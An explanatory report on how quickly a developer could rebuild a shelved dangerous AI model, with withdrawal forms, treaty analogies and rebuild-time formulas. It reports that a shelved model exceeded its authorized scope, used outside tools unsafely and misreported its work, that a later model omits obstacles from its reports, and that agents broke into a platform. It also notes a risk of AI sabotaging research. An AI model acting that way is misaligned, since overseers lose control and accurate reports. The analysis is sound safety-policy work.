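# How quickly a developer could rebuild a shelved dangerous AI system, and how to measure it

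## What a developer keeps when it shelves an AI system

A developer that judges one of its AI systems too dangerous to release or keep using can shelve it by cancelling a launch, cutting off users, stopping a training run or erasing files. After most of these steps, the developer still has something from which it could restore the system. The time this would take, called the rebuild time, depends largely on what it kept. In a recent case of shelving, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

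OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra only days or weeks before its planned launch. The model was to follow GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI launched on 3 September and the first of its models that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model with that rating can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had designed the new version to handle complex tasks without human help and planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal article that broke the story, adds that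 the model did better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks alone and at writing.

But the model behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It did not reliably stay within the scope its user had authorized. It went ahead without asking permission, and at times it tried to use outside tools and services where that might have been unsafe. It also did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness", which NDTV Profit explains as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. She described a trade-off, because OpenAI wants a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle but stops at the limits of its permissions. OpenAI withdrew the model because of its behaviour, and the reports describe its abilities as stronger than before.

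OpenAI kept most of what had produced those abilities when it cancelled the launch. It said that it would not abandon the work altogether and planned to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, before post-training shapes it into a product. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI's plan therefore amounts to keeping the base model and putting it through more post-training. OpenAI also continued the 6.1 generation. A day after the cancellation, it announced GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that ranks below GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost*.

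On 17 November, fifty days after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) leaves open whether it grew from the same base model, and OpenAI may have started work on it well before September, so the fifty days do not measure how fast the company could have restored GPT-6.1. Some of the old trouble remained in the new version. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is close to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want of it) but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work.

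### How a frontier system comes about

Tracing a frontier system (one of the most capable of its time) from the hardware to the customer helps show what remains after a developer cancels its launch.

Developers train AI systems on GPUs, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once, linked so that they work as one machine. OpenAI used more than 100,000 of them to train GPT-6 Astra, its vice president of research, Aidan Clark, told reporters (*OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*, Fast Company Middle East). When training ends, the developer still has the chips, the buildings, the power supply and the engineers who keep everything working. It usually gives them other work immediately. To rebuild a shelved system, the developer would have to take them off that work, which depends more on its priorities than on technology.

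The second ingredient is data. For GPT-5.6, an earlier family of models, OpenAI lists publicly available information from the internet, information from partner organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. The company filters this data for quality and removes some personal and harmful content. It is left with a cleaned dataset, so a team that trains again can skip the collecting and cleaning.

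The developer also keeps the training code, which divides one enormous calculation among thousands of chips and recovers when some fail. Settings fix the size of the model, the mixture of data and the size of each learning step. Engineers find these settings through smaller trial runs, many of which fail, and the failures are worth keeping too because they show a second team what not to try. The code, data, settings and know-how to use them make up the recipe, which is everything needed to train the model again except the chips.

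With these in place the developer trains the base model. A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. The software feeds it a stretch of text, the formula assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software then compares this with the fragment that really came next. The error is the loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct fragment: a confident right answer has a loss near zero, and a confident wrong one a large loss. Next the software nudges every weight w in the direction that lowers the loss:

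w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. Large runs use refinements of this rule. After training on trillions of fragments, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

The weights are the most valuable product of training. Anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model without repeating any of the training. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial disk. Developers also save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, during training so that they do not have to start over after a hardware failure. A full checkpoint contains the weights at that point and the running averages that the software uses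 to set the size of its next updates, so training can resume almost as if it had never stopped.

Post-training turns the base model into a usable system. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. If the model is meant to work on its own, the reinforcement learning takes place in training environments, which are simulated computers, code bases or websites, each with a task and a grader that scores the attempt. Modern systems get much of their skill at long tasks, and many of their habits, from post-training. The developer is left with the environments, the graders, further checkpoints, and logs of the model's attempts. The logs tend to get too little attention, given that a developer can train another model directly on the logs of successful attempts. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs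 so that it gains much of the other's ability.

OpenAI kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that it expected to correct the model's conduct at this later stage. That is plausible, but not certain to work. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that its alignment improvements ranged from the composition of the pre-training data (the data for the base model) to the grading during reinforcement learning, so some causes of bad conduct may lie in the base model itself.

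A developer that shelves an AI system keeps the tests it ran before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch, describes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, as well as outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models. One section describes a simulation built on the company's internal Codex traffic, so records of ordinary staff work also become test material. Another test dates from after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of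 cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A team rebuilding a shelved system can use the old results to see what it could do, and rerun the tests to see when a new system has caught up.

Deployment is the last stage, and it usually expands gradually, from staff to selected customers and then to the public. It adds software for serving the model to many users, filters that block dangerous requests, and more logs. It also gives outsiders the model's outputs, which they can use for their own distillation. A developer that stops before the public launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, avoids most of that exposure. The staff also learn at every stage. Engineers who have made a method work still know that it works, and roughly how, after their employer has erased the files.

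### The forms of withdrawal, from mildest to strongest

A developer withdrawing a system can give up little of this or nearly all of it. The list below is ordered by how much the developer gives up.

| Form of withdrawal | What the developer does | Quickest way back |
|---|---|---|
| Access cut | Blocks some or all users and leaves the weights on its servers | Restore access |
| Training paused | Stops the run and stores the latest checkpoint | Resume from the checkpoint |
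| Ability trained out | Trains the model until it no longer shows the ability, and keeps only this altered version | Train the ability back in |
| Weights locked away | Moves every copy into storage that no one person can open | Obtain the keys and load the weights |
| Weights deleted | Erases every copy, including the base model and the checkpoints | Train again from the recipe |
| Recipe deleted | Erases the code, data, settings and training environments too | Work out the recipe again, then train |
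| Chips and team dispersed | Also sells or reassigns the chips and lets the staff go | Buy chips and hire people, then do all of the above |

Cutting access doesn't change the model, so the developer can restore access with only a decision and some changes to the servers. The cut can be partial. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it limited the most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios noted. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra also belongs at this mild end of the list, since OpenAI withheld a model it had already made.

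A pause in training adds work, because the developer still has to finish the run and test the result. Unlike a cut in access, it holds back abilities that do not exist yet. A developer can do either without the other. OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models in September 2026 and told the press that the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 24 Chasa. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an earlier pause, in which OpenAI stopped certain Astra training for two weeks before restarting it.

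Training an ability out goes further, because the model itself no longer does what made it dangerous. To restore the ability, someone has to gather suitable training data and retrain the model. This may be easy, though, because the altered model keeps its general knowledge and reasoning, and perhaps traces of the ability, so it starts far ahead of an untrained model. A developer that also stored the unaltered version does not need to retrain.

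A developer that locks the weights away can still restore the system, but only after following a procedure. It might encrypt the files, keep them on machines without a network connection and divide the keys among several people. Engineers then need the keyholders' agreement to restore the system, so the length of the delay depends on who the keyholders are. If the company's own executives hold all the keys, they can unlock the weights in an afternoon, whereas an outside keyholder can refuse.

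Deleting the weights is the first step that forces a developer to repeat the training, which would take as many chips and months as before, less whatever the team has since learned to save. Deletion works only if it reaches every copy, and a large developer has many, including checkpoints, backups, compressed versions that are cheaper to run, and files on the machines that served customers. If the base model survives, the developer still has the largest part of the work. If OpenAI had erased the finished weights of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept the base model, the training environments and the graders, it would have had to repeat only the post-training.

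Without the recipe, a team must collect and clean data, write software and repeat the trial runs that led to the right settings before it can train the system again. Erasing the files removes less than it seems to, because the staff remember a great deal and other developers publish their own methods. Dispersing the team and the chips removes at least some of that remembered knowledge and adds the time it takes to hire, buy hardware and find power for it. However, the same people and machines may come together again at a competitor, which could then build a similar system sooner.

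The list is therefore ordered by how much the developer gives up, and the rebuild time need not rise at every step. A developer that holds the keys to a vault may be able to open it sooner than it could complete a half-finished training run. A strong measure also achieves little if the developer has a quicker way to regain the same capability, because a developer in a hurry will take the quickest route. How much time each step adds is an empirical question, and later sections give figures.

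All seven forms assume that the weights have stayed with the developer. If the developer has published them or a thief has copied them, anyone else with a copy and enough chips can keep running the model, even after the developer erases its own files. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as his reason for delaying an open model on an earlier occasion. Samaa TV quotes him as writing that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

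## Deciding whether a capability is being kept or used

A developer that still has a shelved system's weights can keep running it where customers can't see. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, the cancellation by itself did not stop staff from working with the model. If staff already run a model, there is nothing to restore and the rebuild time is zero. The difference between keeping and using a system also matters for rules, since a developer can obey a ban on use and still keep all the files.

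### Four states and how to tell them apart

A capability can be used by the public, used inside the company, kept in a form that can be restored, or not kept. An inspector can tell which by finding out whether a model with the capability is running, whose tasks it works on, who can start it, and what its outputs are used for.

| State | Does the model run? | On whose tasks? | Who can start it? | What do its outputs feed into? |
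|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use by the public | Yes | Those of people outside the company | Anyone to whom the company gives access | Customers' work and the outside world |
| In use inside the company | Yes, or at any moment | The company's own | Staff, or the company's software | Research, products and later models |
| Kept and restorable | No | Nobody's | Named people, after a recorded decision | Nothing |
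| Not kept | It cannot | Nobody's | Nobody, without training a new model | Nothing |

"The public" means anyone outside the company, even a few trusted testers. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, similarly defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, according to the copy of its definitions at CounselStack.

A model may be idle only because nobody needs it at the moment, so it matters who can start it. If any engineer can start it with one command, an inspector should count it as in use inside the company. A model should count as kept only if it has not run for an agreed period and starting it requires the recorded consent of someone other than the person who wants to run it.

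The line between kept and not kept is harder to draw, because a developer with a good recipe can always train the system again. A workable rule is that a developer keeps a capability as long as it holds any weights from which it can restore that capability without training a new base model. These could be the finished weights, a checkpoint, the base model, or a version whose dangerous ability the developer has trained out. A developer that has erased all of these but still has its code and data no longer keeps the capability under this rule, but may be able to rebuild it within months.

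Each state describes a capability, not a whole system, so one system can have capabilities in different states. If a developer trains the ability to write cyberattacks out of a model and continues to sell the model, the model is in public use but that ability is only kept. When several systems share a capability, its state is that of the system in most active use. Locking one model away therefore changes little if staff use another that passes the same test.

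Inspectors can find the evidence in records that developers normally keep. Logs show which model the chips were running, a sample of requests shows whose work it was doing, and the access list shows who could start it. To learn what the outputs were used for, inspectors would have to trace the data behind later training runs. None of this is visible from outside the company. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would therefore give third-party auditors extensive access to the companies. The group thinks that, with some practice, auditors could tell from a model's activity whether it is helping with AI research.

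### Where treaties draw the line

Arms control has dealt with the same distinction between keeping and using a capability for a century. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war, but according to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, it does not prohibit countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Many parties also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which turned the ban into an agreement not to use such weapons first. A government could therefore stockpile the weapons and test them on its own ranges without violating the Protocol. Of the four states, the Protocol restricted only part of the most active one.

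The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans possession as well, which the Geneva Protocol's ban on use had not done 47 years earlier. Its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and they must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. The Chemical Weapons Convention did the same for chemical weapons in 1993.

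New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed both deployed and reserve systems but counted them separately. Each side could have 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the higher limit was meant to restrict "break out", a quick expansion beyond the treaty's limits using launchers held in reserve. The parties monitored spare missiles but did not cap their number, and these missiles mattered less without launchers. Leaving spares uncapped would work less well for AI, because a missile needs a particular kind of launcher, while a model's weights can run on chips that a developer already uses for other work.

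New START also changed which launchers counted as "deployed". Its predecessor, START, treated most launchers as containing a missile, so empty silos still counted after the United States had deactivated their missiles, as did 96 tubes on four submarines that could no longer hold ballistic missiles. New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it contained a missile, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a US State Department fact sheet. This made the count more accurate but required more reporting. Every missile needed a unique identifier, and each loading or removal required a notification.

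Regulators face the same choice with AI. They could presume that every stored model is in use, which is simple to check but gives a developer no credit for switching one off. Or they could go by what each model is actually doing, which requires continuous records. New START itself resorted to a presumption for bombers. Both sides usually kept the bombs in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the planes, and the parties agreed to count each bomber as one warhead.

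The parties also disagreed about when a launcher stopped counting as one. The treaty let a party take a launcher off the count by making it incapable of firing, but Russia never accepted the procedures that the United States used on its submarine tubes and B-52H bombers, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. The Americans had reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the covers shut, which a shipyard can undo. They replied that the treaty did not require irreversible changes and that Russian inspectors could check that the tubes stayed disabled. Training a dangerous ability out of a model raises the same difficulty, because a developer that can restore the ability with modest effort still has it in storage.

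### What rules on AI cover

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the withdrawal and recall of AI systems in terms of availability and use. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system "in the supply chain being made available on the market". A recall applies to systems that deployers (the organisations that use them) already have, and aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use". Neither definition mentions weights. A recall may even leave the developer with more copies, since it can be carried out by returning the system to its provider. Returning a faulty appliance to its maker solves the problem, but a provider can still run a model it has taken back.

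The same article defines both terms for an "AI system", while the EU AI Act's *Article 93* applies them to models. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider could comply by closing access for everyone while keeping the weights on its servers. The Commission may also request "mitigation measures" if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. That broad phrase might cover locking weights away or deleting them, though the article names neither. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that have not reached the market, so this power may not apply to a system that its developer shelves before launch.

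California's SB 53 covers more of the scale because it names storage and internal use separately. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so keeping a model can be a source of danger even if no one uses it. Large developers must also review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. However, the law mostly requires plans and reports, and it does not require developers to delete anything.

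Some companies have gone further in their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had a different remedy for each kind of failure. If the company could not make a model safe enough for users, even with interim measures, it would "de-deploy" the model and could bring it back later. If it could not protect the weights against theft, it would delete them. G42, a UAE technology company, promises only to pause further development when its security falls short, which leaves the existing weights in place. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, reaching version 3.1 in April 2026, so the deletion clause is evidence of what the company once thought reasonable, but not of its current duties.

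Storage needs a separate rule because safeguards against users don't stop someone who steals the weights, who can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that could guide someone through building a weapon of mass destruction. In that example, the developer may offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. If the developer cannot meet these conditions, it should not "deploy or even store" the model.

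### Hard cases

A developer that bars customers from a model but lets its researchers use it to write code and plan experiments for a more capable one is still using the capability. Barring customers prevents them from misusing the model, but if the developer shelved it for ignoring the limits of its permissions, it may ignore them on the company's own machines too. The AI Futures Project considers such internal use important enough to regulate directly. One of its options would allow companies to do AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The delay would postpone the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape their successors to their own ends.

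Distillation complicates this decision because a shelved model's outputs can train a successor even after the developer switches the model off. While the old model writes examples for the new one or grades its answers, it is in use inside the company. But a developer could also run it heavily for a month, store the outputs and then lock the weights away, which the AI Futures Project names as one of the biggest pitfalls of a pause. Once the old model has stopped, its weights are merely kept, but its capability may be moving into the successor as that model trains on the stored outputs. An inspector should therefore test the successor during training. If it passes the capability test, the capability counts as kept or used according to whether the successor is kept or used. The inventory should also include the stored outputs, since the developer could train another base model on them.

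A base model that a developer stores for more training is kept until that training begins. From then on it is in use, because training runs the model on tasks the developer has chosen in order to make a future product. The dangerous capability may return later, since a base model can fail the capability test until it has been post-trained. Until a checkpoint passes the test, the capability is still being kept and the developer is in the middle of rebuilding it. Outsiders have reason to watch for the start of training, because an inspector who waits for a finished product will learn of the rebuild only when it is over. Rules that mention only use leave it unclear whether they apply during this period. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models avoids this problem by listing development, market release and use separately, and OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development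 for its most dangerous category of models.

A model that runs only so that researchers can study its dangers is still in use inside the company, although this use may be worth allowing. While it runs, it can do harm if its confinement fails, and staff could switch it to other work within minutes. Calling it "kept" would hide those runs from anyone who relies on the label. California's *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill that never became law, also treated evaluation as a permitted use. It would have barred developers from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except for purposes such as training it or "reasonable evaluation".

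An exemption for safety research needs limits, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and doubts that a regulator, who knows less than the company, could separate them. It would prefer to make companies publish the code and results of any work they count as safety research. They would then gain little by passing off capabilities work as safety research, because competitors would benefit too. But publishing research on a shelved model may reveal how to do something dangerous. Under the proposal, auditors could approve redactions but would have to ensure that any progress in capabilities was published, which is the wrong rule for such a model. An exemption that covers only studies of the dangerous model itself, and forbids training other models on its outputs, would be better.

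### Whether keeping is already a form of using

Finally, a developer may keep a model that nobody runs but that influences its rivals, who know that it could return. By the tests above, this capability is kept. Someone might object that the developer is already using it, much as states use the weapons they hold in reserve. The argument goes as follows:

1. People use a thing whenever having it brings about an effect that they want.
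2. A restorable model has such effects while it is switched off. Rivals may hold back a release, for instance, or a government may offer better terms in a negotiation.
3. The developer foresees these effects and keeps the model partly for their sake.
4. Therefore, the developer uses the model by keeping it.

Although the second premise is plausible and the third will be true of some developers, the first defines "use" so broadly that it covers things nobody would want to include. A developer's chips and its engineers' skills also impress competitors, so by this definition the developer would be using systems it has never built. The influence also depends on what competitors believe. If the developer secretly erased the weights, competitors would behave exactly as before, and the developer would still count as using a model that no longer existed.

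A developer that threatens to restore a shelved model unless a competitor backs down is arguably using the model, as a robber uses an unloaded gun. A regulator may want to forbid this, but the forbidden act would be the threat. An inspector who checked the developer's servers would still find that the model had not run.

The history of the treaties also counts against the argument that keeping a weapon amounts to using it. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but allowed states to stockpile it, which some did partly to deter gas attacks. If keeping a weapon counted as using it, the Protocol would already have banned stockpiles, and the later conventions would not have needed to prohibit them.

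The objection does show that keeping a model has consequences of its own, and keeping it also creates a risk of theft. Those are reasons to regulate keeping explicitly, as the Biological Weapons Convention does with the word "retain" and SB 53 does with "storage". Stretching "use" to cover keeping would make it harder to know what a developer has agreed to. A company that promises only to stop using a model has made no promise about the weights.

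## Defining the rebuild time

A company that has promised only to stop using a model can start again, and outsiders will want to know how soon. The rebuild time is the time from a decision to restore a shelved capability until a system passes a stated capability test. An estimate must also specify the developer, its resources, such as the number of chips, and the probability of success within that time. An answer such as "three months" means little without these details, because changing any one of them can change the answer to days or years.

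### The parts of the definition

Suppose a company has shelved a model able to break into well-protected computer networks. It has deleted the finished weights but kept the recipe and, in a vault, the base model. To restore the ability, its engineers need 3 days to retrieve the base model, 20 days to free enough chips from other work, and 30 days to repair the old training environments. They can do all three tasks at the same time, but post-training cannot begin until the environments work. Post-training then takes 60 days and the final test takes 10, so the rebuild time is 30 + 60 + 10 = 100 days.

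| What changes in the definition | Rebuild time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 days |
| The count starts when post-training starts | 70 days |
| The model has to succeed in only 1 attempt in 100, not 9 in 10 | 5 days |
| A different developer, with neither base model nor recipe | 900 days |
| The company has a tenth of the chips | 640 days |
| The figure is one the company has a 5% chance of beating, not a 50% chance | 55 days |

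The count should start when the developer decides to rebuild, because everything it does afterwards is part of the rebuild. But outsiders seldom learn of a decision when it happens, so an agreement might start the count at the first action they can detect. If inspectors notice nothing until post-training starts, they will count only 70 of the 100 days. Counting from the end of a ban can also give 70 days, since the developer could free the chips and repair the environments while the ban still held.

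The finishing test has to name a capability, a success rate and the conditions, such as the tools the model may use. Suppose that the base model, when its prompt includes worked examples of attacks, already breaks into one test network in a hundred. If that is enough to pass, the engineers can skip post-training. They need 3 days to open the vault and 2 for a shorter test. A rate this low can still be dangerous because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability

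1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in n = 100 independent attempts is 63%. The success rate that the test requires should therefore depend on what an attacker loses when an attempt fails. The test should not require features that only a commercial product needs, such as filters or a pleasant manner, because the rebuilt system becomes dangerous before it is ready to release as a product.

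The rebuild time depends on what the developer has kept and what its staff know. In the example, a newcomer spends 680 days working out a recipe and finding chips, 150 days training a base model, and then the same 70 days as the original company. The rebuild time also depends on the developer's resources, which include chips, money, staff and any AI models that help with the work. The figure for a tenth of the chips assumes that post-training takes ten times as long, though real training may not slow down by exactly that much. An estimate should also include the resources the developer could assemble in an emergency. For example, a company that normally gives research a third of its chips could switch off its products and use all of them for the rebuild.

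### Adding up the steps

Some steps in a rebuild have to wait for others, and some can run side by side. A chain is a series of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it. A route takes as long as its longest chain, and the developer's rebuild time is that of its quickest route. If dᵢ is the duration of step i, the time for route r is

Tᵣ = the largest value, over all chains in r, of the sum of dᵢ along the chain

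and the rebuild time is

T = the smallest value of Tᵣ over all available routes

The route through the base model has three chains. The one that starts at the vault takes 3 + 60 + 10 = 73 days, the one that starts with the chips takes 90, and the one that starts with the environments takes 100. The company's second route, training a new base model from the recipe, takes 20 + 150 + 60 + 10 = 240 days, so the first route sets the rebuild time.

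The formula shows which safeguards add time. If the company adds keyholders to the vault, and retrieving the base model then takes 18 days instead of 3, the rebuild time stays at 100 days because the engineers are still repairing the environments when the vault opens. Retrieval adds to the rebuild time only if it takes more than 30 days. Deleting the base model raises the rebuild time to 240 days, however well the company guards everything else. Speeding up a single step also has a limited effect. Repairing the environments in 15 days instead of 30 saves only 10 days, because the engineers would then have to wait for chips.

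### Why the answer is a range

Nobody knows in advance how long each step will take. A training run may crash, or the first attempt at post-training may fail. The rebuild time is therefore a probability distribution, and any single figure is a point on it. In symbols, R_q is the time for which

P(T ≤ R_q) = q

so R₀.₅ is the median, and R₀.₀₅, the 5th percentile, is the time that the developer would beat in one case out of twenty.

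Adding up the best guesses for each step will not give the median rebuild time. If two preparations run side by side and each has a 50% chance of being ready within 30 days, there is only a 25% chance that both are ready by then, assuming their delays are unrelated. Parallel steps therefore make a route slower than the best guesses suggest. Trying several alternative routes at once has the opposite effect. If two independent routes each have a 20% chance of working within 60 days, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. In practice, routes often need the same chips and staff, and a developer with only enough for one route may pick the slower one.

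*Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) models a nuclear weapons programme as a network of tasks with uncertain durations. The country building the weapon tries to minimise the programme's expected duration, while an opponent tries to lengthen it by delaying some of the tasks. Expected duration is a sensible target for a project manager, but someone who has to be ready for the project's completion needs to know how early the project could finish.

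Suppose that the invented company's median is 100 days, its 5th percentile is 55, and the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Outsiders who need 90 days to respond would be too late in about 39% of cases, even though 90 days is less than the median. If they could respond in 50 days, they would be too late in about 3%. A safety judgement should therefore rest on the fast end of the distribution. The 5th percentile is a convention, and a lower one would be appropriate for a capability that could kill very many people.

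The fast end is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on routes that the analyst may have overlooked. Using the most optimistic duration for every step does not solve this. If a route has three independent steps in a row, each with a 5% chance of going as fast as its optimistic figure, all three will do so about once in 8,000 cases. The analyst should state a percentile for the whole rebuild and list the routes the estimate is based on.

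### The one-year figure for Iran

Diplomats used a similar measure in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework agreed that April, defines Iran's "breakout timeline" as the time it would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. Fissile material can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. American officials estimated the timeline at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

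Iran's likeliest fissile material was highly enriched uranium. Gas centrifuges spin uranium in gas form to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, from under 1% in nature to about 90%. Roughly,

breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does per month)

Under the deal, Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which only 5,060 would enrich uranium, all of them first-generation IR-1s. Breakout time is inversely proportional to enrichment capacity. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that, with the same stock of uranium, Iran would need about 13 times the permitted capacity to cut its breakout time from a year to four weeks.

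The deal also left Iran with more work to do, by shrinking its stock of partly enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and limiting its enrichment to 3.67%. Partly enriched uranium gives a country a long head start. In natural uranium, every kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kg of other uranium. At 3.67% enrichment it comes with 26 kg, at 20% with 4 kg, and at 90% with about a tenth of a kilogram. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort of making weapons-grade material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). A stored base model shortens a rebuild in much the same way.

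The International Crisis Group, which works on preventing conflicts, pointed out that experts calculated different breakout times from these same public inputs. They had to guess the centrifuges' average efficiency, how long Iran would need to rearrange them for higher enrichment, how many would break, how fast Iran could install more, and how much uranium it would waste. Some sophisticated outside estimates were as short as 2.7 months, against the nominal year, according to the CSIS's *The Other Sides of Renegotiating the JCPOA Iran Nuclear Agreement*. The Arms Control Association notes that breakout analysts often worked from the worst case, which is an informal way of looking at the fast end of the range.

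In a reply published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Alan Kuperman, a critic of the deal, agreed that breakout would take about a year if Iran used only about 5,000 centrifuges, started with no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and needed the standard 25 kg of highly enriched uranium for a bomb. But he called all three assumptions falsely optimistic. The first was open to question because the deal put the surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of destroying them, so Iran might reinstall some during a breakout. The third is easier to defend. Experienced nuclear powers have built warheads with less than 25 kg, but the Arms Control Association thinks that Iran, which had never built a bomb, would probably have needed at least that much.

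### What the one-year figure left out

The year covered enriching the uranium but not building a weapon. Iran would then have had to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, assemble it with explosives and a detonator, and fit the result to a missile. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) justifies leaving out these later steps by calling the production of fissile material "the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that takes longest and so sets the schedule.

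Official estimates did not always support this. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence thought that Iran would need about a year for the steps other than enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Intelligence officials assumed that Iran could do this work while it enriched uranium, so a weapon would have taken about a year in total. By March 2022, with the deal breaking down, a US official put the time for enrichment at as little as one week, but the estimate for the other steps was still about a year. Breakout time had fallen by a factor of about fifty, yet the time to a finished weapon had hardly changed, because the longest chain of steps now included designing the bomb. Likewise, if weapon design took a year anyway, extending enrichment from two or three months to twelve at the start of the deal added little to the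 total, though at least one step, shaping the core, has to wait for the uranium.

Negotiators still had a good reason to measure enrichment, because inspectors could see it at declared sites. The later steps are easier to hide and harder to quantify, according to the Arms Control Association. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the breakout figure was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals. For the same reason, an estimate for AI could give one figure for the whole rebuild and another for the part that outsiders can observe.

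The omission of secret sites was more serious, because the rebuild formula takes the minimum over all routes and the one-year figure covered only the route through Iran's declared plants. The US energy secretary's statement on the deal, reproduced by USIP, listed four pathways to a weapon: uranium enrichment at each of two declared plants, plutonium from a reactor, and a covert programme. US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants than declared ones, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls a "sneak-out". Hidden centrifuges could have made the time shorter than a year.

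Supporters and opponents of the deal disagreed about how well inspections covered this gap. The White House said that Iran would have to let inspectors investigate suspicious sites anywhere in the country. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020), by an American group opposed to the deal, argues that the deal hindered inspectors from investigating suspected covert work and did nothing to block work on the weapon itself. The Congressional Research Service reports that US and international officials were confident of detecting a breakout at either kind of site, and that neither group has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment. Their confidence addresses the worry about a surprise breakout, but the one-year figure is still not an estimate of the quickest route. For AI, the equivalent of a secret plant would be an undeclared copy of the weights, or a cluster of chips that inspectors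 do not know about.

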